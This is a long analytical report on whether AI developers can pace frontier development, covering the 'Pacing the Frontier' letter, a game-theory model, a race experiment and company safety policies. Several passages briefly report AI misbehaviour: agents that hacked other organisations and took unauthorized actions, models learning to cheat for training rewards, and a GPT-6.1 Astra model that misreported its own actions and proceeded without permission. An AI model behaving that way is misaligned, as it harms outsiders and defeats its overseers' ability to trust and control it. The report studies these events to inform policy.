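*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that staff of the leading AI companies published in July, warns that automated research could push AI beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. It also says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. More than 1,300 people have signed it, including Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

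The letter's signatories want the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a slowdown would need. The tools are for use if slowing down ever becomes necessary, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories are therefore asking for less than the slowdown that Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. Anthropic had made a similar request on 4 June, becoming the first leading developer to call for a mechanism for a globally coordinated pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

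The day the letter came out, Altman said in a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could adapt. When Amodei's essay appeared in September, Altman agreed with it the same day. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* also reports that Musk replied "Dario is right" and that Hassabis was among those who agreed on the need for a slower pace. Hassabis had already called for an international standards body for new models. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, supported independent auditors but warned against letting a handful of organisations control AI.

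Altman disagreed with Amodei on one point. He welcomed a federal law but wrote on 13 September that companies did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before starting. They can share safety methods and admit evaluators now, but competition law is still an obstacle to an agreement to delay their products. Altman's position therefore leaves them free to do the parts of the plan that require the least sacrifice.

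Still, public agreement between rivals has some value even if it binds nobody. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that the letter helps create "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. He meant that each signatory now knows that the others are worried, and knows that they know he is worried too. This should matter to a company that would slow down only if its rivals did.

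### What a law would have to limit

In November Amodei turned the plan into five principles for American legislation. He asks for compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the most capable models. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

Mowshowitz supports the principles but doubts they are strong enough to change what developers do. The large developers already test their models before release, so a law requiring tests would change little unless someone could act on the results. A company that did not care about the spirit of the rules could write a risk report that satisfied an auditor but revealed nothing. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and kept a separate policy of its own.

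Speed limits would change more, but they are hard to define and verify. On ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk*, Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models in the newsletter Interconnects, argued that nobody can measure the frontier whose pace developers would have to control. The critic in The New Indian Express points out that the arms treaties Amodei cites as an example capped missiles, which satellites could count. From outside, a data centre training its own successor looks the same as one answering users' questions.

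A law could require a developer to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a new model to help build the next one. Suppose a developer produces a new generation every 120 days, each with the help of the last. If a 75-day wait delayed the whole cycle, a generation would take 195 days, and the developer would produce about 1.9 a year instead of 3. The real effect would be smaller, because staff could keep working with the older model during the wait. An evaluator inside the company could check compliance from two dates, the day the model was finished and the day staff first used it for research, so nobody would have to measure progress or agree on how capable the model was.

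### When rivals who want only profit would hold back

All of this assumes that companies might keep to a slower pace even though each would profit from speeding up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, worked out when two firms that care only about profit would keep to the slower pace without a government forcing them.

Each firm develops AI at a speed between 0 (a complete stop) and 1 (full speed), which it can change at any time. A firm at full speed gains one unit of capability per unit of time. Safety knowledge improves at a constant speed, g, which is also between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm's AI stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that limit, a disaster can happen at any moment, at a rate called the hazard, and it would end both firms' profits for good. If the hazard is 0.9, the chance of a disaster within one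 unit of time is 59 percent.

Each unit of progress by a firm raises its own profits by α and lowers its rival's by β. Since α is larger than β, both firms become richer if they advance together.

Suppose the firms are level and at the safe limit. If both move at speed g, they stay safe and their profits grow at a rate of g(α − β). If both race, their profits grow at a rate of α − β, but they face the hazard. Racing therefore gives them extra growth of (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard is smaller than that, each firm does better by racing, and no promise to go slowly will last. If the hazard is larger, both would prefer to go slowly together.

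Suppose one firm is slightly ahead and its rival always races. If the leader slows to speed g, it loses growth of (1 − g)α, because its own progress slows while its rival's does not. In return, it escapes the hazard until the rival catches up. Slowing down is worth doing if the hazard is above (1 − g)α. In that case, the firms will not all keep racing, because the leader would gain by slowing down.

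Between these two thresholds, both outcomes are stable. The firms race if each expects the other to race, and they go slowly once they are level if each expects the other to do so. Abraham and colleagues' assurance game has the same structure.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh consider a hazard equivalent to 0.9 and a leader at the safe limit, 0.1 units ahead of its rival. If the leader slows to speed g, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. The table shows the value of each choice to the leader, as a multiple of its initial rate of profit. The figure for a rival that also goes slowly comes from the same formulas.

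| The leader's choice | The rival always races | The rival goes slowly once level |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.3448 | 0.3448 |
| Slow to speed g | 0.3396 | 0.3699 |

The leader does slightly worse by slowing down if its rival will race regardless, but it gains more than that by slowing down if the rival will also hold back. It should therefore slow down if it thinks there is more than about a 17 percent chance that its rival will follow. These numbers are only illustrative, but in the range between the thresholds, a firm may need only modest confidence in its rival, so a public letter or a friendly post from a competitor can matter.

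This is more hopeful than the models in which each team chooses only once, because the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can reward restraint and punish a breach. They can agree to go slowly and threaten to race forever if either breaks the agreement. Below the upper threshold, this threat is believable because racing would then be in each firm's interest.

Faster progress on safety also helps. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the thresholds fall to 0.2 and 0.4, so a constant hazard of 0.9 would be enough to make the leader slow down whatever its rival did.

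### What happens to the lead

In this model, however, the leader gives up its whole lead. It slows down while the rival catches up at full speed, and then both go slowly. Amodei would let companies do this among themselves, but he rules it out for democracies facing China unless there is an agreement. A leader is less willing to give up a larger lead. In the numerical example, a leader that is 0.3 units ahead would do better to race forever than to wait for its rival to catch up. The model therefore supports pacing between close competitors such as Anthropic and OpenAI more strongly than a slowdown by a country that is far ahead. Fudenberg and Koh nevertheless think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

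Delay also makes cooperation harder. If both firms have already passed the safe limit, their AI stays dangerous after they stop, until safety knowledge catches up. With a constant hazard of 0.9, two evenly matched firms would stop and wait only if they were within about 0.06 units of the limit, and beyond that each would prefer to keep racing. They would pass that point after racing for 0.12 units of time.

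### Hidden models and the value of openness

Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where developers keep models in-house, so a firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival releases a product, after a fixed delay. A firm can then break the agreement and race in secret. By the time its rival notices and responds, the firm that cheated has a lead it will keep.

The amount of secrecy an agreement can withstand depends on the hazard. With the same values of α, β and g, and a constant hazard of 0.9, the firms can keep to a slow pace if they detect cheating within about 0.61 units of time. At a hazard of 0.6, they must detect it within about 0.09 units. When the danger is only moderate, the firms have less to lose from a race, so the agreement can tolerate less cheating. Below the lower hazard threshold, they race even if they can detect cheating immediately.

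Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, and mention embedded evaluators such as METR as a way to do it. This would work only if rivals learned from the evaluators roughly how capable the internal models were. If the evaluators reported only that a company followed good safety procedures, its competitors still would not know whether it was secretly racing.

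This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that the race is more dangerous when every team knows how capable the others are. In their model, a team that learns a rival is close behind can respond only by taking more risk. It cannot slow down and wait to see whether the rival does the same. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can use what it learns to check whether its rival is keeping a promise, and respond if it is not. So openness is more likely to help when rivals have an agreement to check and can respond quickly. Without an agreement, news that a competitor has caught up may start a race.

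An evaluator could also confirm that a company's best internal model is no more capable than its public one without revealing how the company built it. Rivals would then know that the company wasn't cheating, but would get no help in catching up.

### Where the model is too simple

The model has only two firms, and both know how great the hazard is. Real developers disagree about it, and one that thinks the danger is small can draw a more worried rival into racing, as in Abraham and colleagues' game. A third firm makes things worse in much the same way if it cares less about disaster and can catch up. It can take the lead while the other two hold back, and the danger depends on the most capable AI, no matter who owns it.

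In the model, safety knowledge also improves at the same rate, g, whatever the firms do. In reality, companies do much of the safety research, and a company that moved engineers from building AI systems to testing them would raise g. However, Amodei's argument about 2023 suggests that if researchers learn about safety mainly by studying capable systems, a complete stop could eventually slow their progress, whereas a steady pace might not.

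The firms lose only their own profits in a disaster. In the numerical example, a hazard of 0.4 means a 33 percent chance of disaster in every unit of time, a risk that might horrify everyone else, but both firms still race because the extra growth is worth it to them. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to hold back if they counted the public's losses. Since most do not, voluntary pacing could fail even when it is overwhelmingly in the public's interest, which is a strong argument for Amodei's law.

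The model also assumes that the race has no end point. Firms keep earning profits as long as there is no disaster, so a rival can always punish a firm that cheats. Han and colleagues, and Abraham and colleagues, found that such threats lose their force when the prize is close. If the first developer to reach a certain level would gain a decisive advantage, cooperation is likely to be more fragile than Fudenberg and Koh's thresholds imply.

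### Who decides when the pause is over

A company that slows down voluntarily also decides when to speed up again. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused training of GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company resumed because it had solved the problem or because it could not wait any longer.

Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. Mowshowitz points out that Amodei does not explain how the company would find this out, or why it would then stop. Mowshowitz also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. If Amodei would still refuse, China is not the real reason he objects to a pause.

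Karpf's main question is whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. He describes Anthropic as currently winning the race, and says it was preparing to go public when Amodei wrote his essay. Even a sincere chief executive in that position has investors who expect growth.

Amodei's limit on how far to slow down makes this problem harder. If democracies may slow only by as much as they lead, the slowdown ends when China has nearly caught up, whether or not the safety work is finished. Suppose a developer with an eight-month lead slows down and discovers after seven months that its model deceives its testers. It has one month left to fix the fault, and during that month it will be most tempted to accept weak evidence that the fault is gone.

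Embedded evaluators could tell the public that the company had resumed too early, but they could not make it stop. A law could, if it gave a regulator or a court the power to decide when a model was safe enough to use in building the next one. This would remove the profit motive from the decision, but the government would still fear losing the lead to China, and Trump has said the country must stay ahead.

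## Evidence on whether rivals cut safety under pressure

The race models predict that developers who fear being overtaken will take fewer precautions. In a laboratory game, people playing companies behaved partly as predicted. Real developers have rewritten safety promises with their rivals in mind, but they have also held back models at some disadvantage to themselves.

### A race between 338 players

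In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, who also worked on the earlier race simulations, recruited people online and paired them as rivals. Each ran an imaginary company that was developing a technology. The analysis covers 338 participants.

In each round, both players chose simultaneously between Safe and Unsafe development. A Safe move took a player one step forward, while an Unsafe move took them one and a half steps and earned more immediately. Players could see their rival's previous move and both players' positions. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each extra round had a one-in-five chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and the players split the points if they tied.

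Players who won or tied after making Unsafe moves risked losing everything they had earned. The risk grew with the share of Unsafe moves, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. With a 60 percent maximum, a winner who had played Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 20 percent chance of losing everything.

Under these rules, each player had a reason to be careless, though under the two higher caps both would do worse if both were careless. In a race of average length, nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would expect 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe would expect 61 each under the 10 percent cap, 27 under the 60 percent cap and 7 under the 90 percent cap. But against a rival who always chose Safe, one Unsafe move was enough to win all 100 points, and it carried only a 10 percent chance of a setback even under the highest cap.

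Before running the experiment, Domingos and Han put their main predictions on record. They expected players to be more careful under the 90 percent cap than under the 60 percent cap, and they expected players' general attitude to risk, measured in a separate task, to predict their choices. Neither prediction held. Players made unsafe moves often under both caps, at about the same rate.

The strongest other pattern the researchers found was that players copied each other. In their fullest analysis, when a player was level with the rival and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe (a coefficient of 0.607). If such a player had a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe after a Safe move by the rival, the chance after an Unsafe move would be about 65 percent.

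The evidence on falling behind is weaker, although the study's title refers to it. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe next by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant in an analysis that ignored each player's opening move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, being ahead was associated with slightly more risk-taking.

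Patterns that researchers find after their main predictions fail are more likely to be coincidences. Domingos and Han also warn that these patterns do not prove causation, because a rival's Unsafe move may have been a response to something the player did earlier.

A more basic limit is that the experiment varied the danger but had every participant compete, so it cannot show that competition made anyone less careful. People might have chosen Unsafe just as often with no opponent, since it paid more in every round. A test of competition would need a comparison group, such as players who ran the same race alone or pairs who shared the prize whoever won. The game was also built on the assumption that carelessness is faster. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster would mostly hurt other people.

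The experiment does support the idea that people's caution depends on what they see their rivals do. That adds to the worry about a race to the bottom, but it also gives some support to the idea of a race to the top, because players whose rivals had been careful were more likely to switch to being careful themselves.

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Two leading developers have safety policies that make some of their commitments depend on what rivals do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the safeguards its models need once they reach dangerous levels of ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or self-improvement. OpenAI may lower these requirements if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall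 risk, announce it publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause when it appeared.

The conditions rule out the simplest kind of downward spiral, in which two companies that both follow this clause keep undercutting each other, because each would have to stay stricter than the other. But the least careful developer would still determine how far the others could lower their safety standards, much as in Polborn's model.

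How much harm that would do depends on the type of danger. A second supplier that is only slightly stricter does little to prevent misuse, because a terrorist can use the least strict one. The risks of losing control of AI systems, however, add up across companies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careless rival has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster by losing control of its system and OpenAI has a 2 percent chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 11.8 percent. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards until its risk was 8 percent, it would still be safer than its rival, but the combined chance would be 17.2 percent. The condition about overall risk ought to forbid this, though OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met.

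The clause may not last, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, commits the company to more caution when rivals are behind or careful. The first two of these commitments concern models that could replace its whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

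| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed its rivals' precautions, delaying as needed |
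| A rival adopts a clearly better precaution that would cost Anthropic no more | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these commitments covers a rival that is both close behind and careless, which is the most dangerous situation in the race models. For cases outside the table, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer.

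### The promise Anthropic gave up

In a 2023 policy quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures could not keep up. The promise did not mention rivals. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes it as a commitment to stop both development and deployment if adequate safeguards were not ready before a model reached the next level of danger. Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February 2026 and removed the promise.

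The company openly acknowledged that competition played a part. It argued in the new policy that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. In a statement to Business Insider, it cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. An executive told TIME, as quoted in Semafor, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

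This is the best-documented case of a developer weakening a safety commitment under competitive pressure, because the developer itself named the pressure. But competition was only part of the explanation. Anthropic (2026) also wrote in the announcement that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had arrived by the time such studies finished. A company without rivals would also struggle to interpret these tests, although it might be able to wait for the trial.

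How much a precaution would burden Anthropic seems to have affected whether the company kept it. In May 2025 it introduced filters against help with chemical and biological weapons without waiting for its rivals, at what it called reasonable cost, and it kept them. It expected that a company might be unable to put some later safeguards in place alone, such as protection against the most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND had described as "currently not possible". Anthropic gave up its promise to pause until such safeguards were ready, which set no limit on the delay and could have stopped the company for years while its rivals moved on. This is what the models would predict if safety suffers most where it slows a developer most.

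Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments were worth much. A promise that a company can withdraw when competition gets harder also does little to reassure a rival that would hold back only if others did.

### Less time for testing

A company can also give in to pressure by testing its models for less time, without changing any of its promises. In April 2025, The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since the release of GPT-4. OpenAI's framework from the same month helps explain why, though it does not include how long the tests took. New training methods let the company release better models more often, so it wanted automated tests that could keep up, along with occasional slower, deeper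 studies.

Shorter safety testing is not always worse, because software can check a model for known dangers faster than people can, and perhaps more thoroughly. But someone has to notice an unfamiliar danger before anyone can automate a test for it, so cutting testing time matters most for failures that nobody has seen yet.

Anthropic has also loosened parts of its policy, according to its public list of changes. In October 2024 it began allowing six months of accumulated improvements to a model before requiring a full assessment, up from three, saying that the shorter interval had forced its teams to test frequently rather than thoroughly. In May 2025, the month it activated its stricter safeguards, it decided that its security standard did not need to prevent sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It gave technical reasons for both changes and did not mention rivals. The reasons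 may be sound, but a company short of time would also have an incentive to give them.

Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), drawing on reporting by Bloomberg, describes an episode from February 2025 that suggests how strong the pressure can be. Members of Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was close to release, might help people make biological weapons. Competitors were hurrying out their own models, and Amodei was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He told the team to take the time it needed. After almost a week of tests, the staff concluded that the model was less dangerous than they had feared, and the company released it slightly late.

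The warning led to extra tests despite the pressure, but Amodei called the decision to delay "painful". If a delay of a few days is painful, a company will find it much harder to wait months for a laboratory study.

### Delays and a cancelled release

In 2026 both companies accepted longer delays. Anthropic held back Mythos, its most capable model, from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos that blocks high-risk requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. The Next Web reports that Fable 5 topped every major benchmark. Anthropic began holding back its best model in February, the same month it dropped its promise to pause, which is a reason not to judge a company's conduct only by its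 written commitments.

A company that holds back a finished model mostly loses sales. If its staff keep using the model for research, the next generation need not arrive any later. Pausing training puts the company at a greater disadvantage in a race, because it delays the next generation.

That summer, after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems, both companies paused some training. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards, and it may learn to cheat to get them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the largest planned run of this kind was still on hold on 18 August. The company had also started to monitor its models much more closely, which took roughly 20 percent as much computing power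 as running the monitored models.

Anthropic stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Some product teams stopped developing new features. By 1 September the company had resumed most of the training, though some high-risk environments stayed closed until staff reviewed them or improved monitoring.

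OpenAI and Anthropic made these real sacrifices while racing each other. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Nolan (2026) observed that the two now seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety, while taking care not to slow so much that customers would leave for a better model. But the pauses came after embarrassing accidents. Roon, an X user whom many believe to be an OpenAI researcher, welcomed the pauses and added, "Next time let’s do it proactively".

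GPT-6 Astra also tested a promise in OpenAI's 2025 framework to halt development of any model with a "Critical" ability in cybersecurity until the company had specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached that level. By 18 August it had set stricter security requirements, which some of Astra's training and testing already met, while much other work stayed paused. On 1 September it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical level, and it released Astra that month with stronger safeguards. OpenAI could say that it had met its condition, but it had written the new requirements itself within a few weeks and then judged its own compliance.

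On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had scrapped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said in the report that the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. It was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreporting what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. In November, OpenAI confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had held the model back, and acknowledged that its new requirements were slowing releases.

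OpenAI gave up a new model shortly before its developer conference, while Anthropic was releasing new models. This is the strongest single piece of evidence against a simple race to the bottom. But customers would have noticed these faults, and OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell. The case is therefore weaker evidence of what a company would do with a model that worked well for customers and worried only the researchers who study hidden aims.

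Anthropic's most recent delay was to its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. In November, Amodei announced that the company had moved the start "by at least six weeks, from November to January" to allow time to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment. He also announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. These details appear in TechTrenches, whose author is sceptical of both measures.

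The two measures differ from the summer pauses because the company adopted them to prevent problems and because they slow research as well as sales. They are also small. The 14 days are less than a quarter of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require of everyone, and the author points out that Anthropic's products kept appearing on time. The company's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning of the news. The rise is hard to interpret because index funds had to buy the stock that day, but there is no sign in it that investors saw the delay as a serious loss.

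### What outsiders can verify

Both companies publish their policies and Anthropic lists its changes, so anyone can check the written commitments. Release dates are public too. A pause in training is harder to check because it happens inside the company. TechTrenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts.

That delay has some outside support. In its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, Anthropic told investors it had "recently" chosen to postpone pretraining a new model for more than a month. Because a false statement there would carry legal risk, even the TechTrenches author believes the company postponed something. The prospectus cannot show whether the company needed the extra weeks anyway, for example because its engineers were not ready.

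Embedded evaluators could do better, since they could compare a company's internal schedule with what it tells the public. But Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks companies have limited what evaluators can see because they want to protect their technical secrets. After the summer's accidents, both companies asked METR to review what had gone wrong, but rivals can't learn from a review of one accident whether a company is still going slowly. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the temporary pauses were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

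The public record also probably makes companies look more cautious than they are. A company has good reason to announce that it delayed a model for safety, and to keep quiet about skipping a test. Outsiders learn about skipped tests mainly from leaks and departing staff.

Even a complete record would have the same problem as Domingos and Han's experiment. All these developers have rivals, so nobody can see how long Anthropic or OpenAI would have waited without them. A six-week delay shows that competition does not rule out caution, but the developer might have waited six months if it had no rivals.

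### Aviation

Some older industries have had decades of both competition and accidents, so they offer comparisons that AI cannot. Commercial aviation is the most encouraging example, since aircraft makers and airlines compete hard and flying has become far safer. Will Hunt (2020), in *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*, studied the industry's adoption of AI and found little sign of a race to the bottom. Companies had been slow to use AI where a fault could bring down an aircraft.

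Pressure from a close competitor contributed to dangerous decisions on the 737 MAX at Boeing, a company with a strong reputation for safety. When Airbus offered airlines a more fuel-efficient version of its rival A320, Boeing updated the 737 and wanted airlines to be able to fly the new version without expensive extra pilot training. It added software, unknown to pilots, that could push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had misled the US regulator.

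The aftermath of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes explains why such failures are rare in aviation. The crashes were public, and government investigators found the cause. Regulators worldwide grounded the aircraft within days of the second crash, and it stayed out of service in the United States for 20 months. Boeing lost far more than it could have saved on training.

Some of this carries over to AI. Accidents such as the attack on Hugging Face are visible, and they led to real changes within weeks. But the companies chose METR and the other outside reviewers, whereas an airline cannot choose who investigates its crash. A regulator must also certify an aircraft before it can carry passengers, but no American authority has to approve a new AI model. Liability is less certain too, since California's suit against OpenAI has not yet settled how much a developer must pay when its agents harm outsiders.

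The biggest difference between aviation and AI is the size of the worst possible accident. The aviation industry learned from its crashes, and even the worst of them left people able to apply the lesson. The same method suits AI's everyday faults, but it would fail for a disaster that left nobody able to correct the mistake.

### Banking

Banking is a closer comparison for the hidden dangers of AI, because a bank can take large risks for years while appearing healthy. Economists have studied for decades whether competition leads banks to take such risks, and the results are mixed.

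Michael Keeley argued in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990) that American banks had once been cautious because their licences were valuable. Rules that limited competition guaranteed them good profits, which they would lose if they failed. As competition reduced those profits, he argued, banks had less to lose and took more risk. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a gamble gives a bank a 90 percent chance of earning 8 and a 10 percent chance of going bust. The average gain is 7.2. If the bank's future profits are worth 100, the expected loss is 10, so it refuses the gamble. If competition reduces those profits to 50, the expected loss is only 5, so it accepts.

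Other evidence suggests that competition can reduce risk. Jith Jayaratne and Philip Strahan (1998), in *Entry Restrictions, Industry Evolution, and Dynamic Efficiency*, studied what happened when American states let banks open branches more freely. Banks' losses on bad loans fell because better-run banks grew at the expense of worse ones. Thorsten Beck, Olivier De Jonghe and Glenn Schepens (2013), in *Bank Competition and Stability*, found that the effect of competition varied widely between countries. It increased risk more where governments insured deposits more generously, so others would pay if a bank failed.

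Their finding bears most directly on AI because most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on outsiders. Developers are therefore like a bank whose depositors don't need to worry about losing their money, and competition should be more dangerous than if developers had to cover the losses themselves. Keeley's argument also gives a reason to expect a developer with a secure lead and large future profits to be more careful than one that is struggling to survive.

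Better-run banks succeeded only if customers and investors could tell them apart, at least roughly, and lenders eventually find out which loans have gone bad. Nobody has a comparable measure of whether an AI developer has neglected a rare danger. Bank regulators can also require a bank to fund a minimum share of its lending with its shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. Many banks have failed despite those rules, most notably in 2008. AI developers face no such requirement, and a government that wanted to impose one would first have to decide what to measure.

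## Whether rivals would carry on if the leader slowed

The owners argument depends on a rival that keeps improving after the leader slows down, until the rival takes over. The calculation based on an eight-month lead assumed that Chinese developers would do this. But some of their progress comes from following American companies, so they may slow down when the leader does.

In December 2026 an analyst for ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, tried to estimate the size of this effect. The analyst concluded that the United States could slow down and keep its lead more easily than many people think, and so could regulate its own developers without waiting for an agreement with China. The estimate depends on how far Chinese models trail American ones now (about 6 to 7 months) and how far they would trail if they could not follow them (about 13 to 14 months).

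### How far behind Chinese models are

The first figure comes mainly from Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one score for each model. Since 2023 American developers have built every model at the top of its index, and Chinese models have trailed them by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. Epoch measures the gap using public release dates. American companies often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, so the ChinaTalk analyst thinks the true lead is about two months longer.

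Government testers have reached similar figures. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, put DeepSeek's V4 about eight months behind the leading American models. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that models with published weights were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

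Other estimates put China much closer. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 said the gap had "effectively closed", because Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7 percent in March (Business Today, *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*). Alvin Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, put the gap at two to three months, down from 12–14. Graylin spent 35 years building technology businesses in China and is now at the Asia Society, a US institution.

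How many months a lead in test scores represents depends on how fast scores are rising. A two-point lead equals two months if the best score rises by one point a month, but eight months if it rises by one point every four months. The estimate also depends on the test. Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found Chinese models four to six months behind on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on tests with secret questions, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. He suspects that Chinese developers "teach to the test", possibly without meaning to. The shortest estimates are therefore probably too short.

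By November the gap seemed to be growing. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, scored Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The firm had recently changed its scoring, which accounts for some of the difference.

All of these figures measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, distinguishes this backward-looking gap from the forward-looking one, which is how long the follower will need to reach today's best model. Anyone planning a slowdown needs the forward-looking figure. If a step took the leader seven months but would take a follower working alone a year, the leader could stop for a year before the follower drew level.

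### How a follower keeps up

The ChinaTalk analyst calls the Chinese method "drafting", after the way a cyclist uses far less energy by riding close behind another, who blocks the wind.

The leader has to find out what works by experiment, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that experiments use most of a developer's computing power. When the leader releases a model, its rivals learn that the approach works and can concentrate on it. After OpenAI released o1, the first model of its kind to reason at length before answering, several companies built their own within months, sometimes with several times less computing power. Followers can also save money by waiting, because leaders pay a premium for the newest datasets and practice tasks, which sellers often offer more widely at much lower prices a few months later.

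The follower can then distil the finished model by sending it many questions and training on the answers. The leader's model acquired its skills expensively, by trying many solutions and being rewarded for those that worked, but the follower's model can train directly on working solutions. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model, which raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 percent. The same article reports Anthropic's finding that five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that once one Chinese developer has distilled a leading model, others can distil from that developer's model.

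Followers also pick up ideas from papers, conversations and departing staff, and sometimes by spying.

The ChinaTalk analyst used work by the Institute for Progress to estimate how much distillation helps Chinese developers. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Judging by how much extra computing power has improved models in the past, this should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. The institute estimated from experiments that distillation shortens this lead by about 6.5 months, which leaves a gap close to the one Epoch measures. The analyst thinks drafting as a whole helps somewhat more, because it includes more than distillation.

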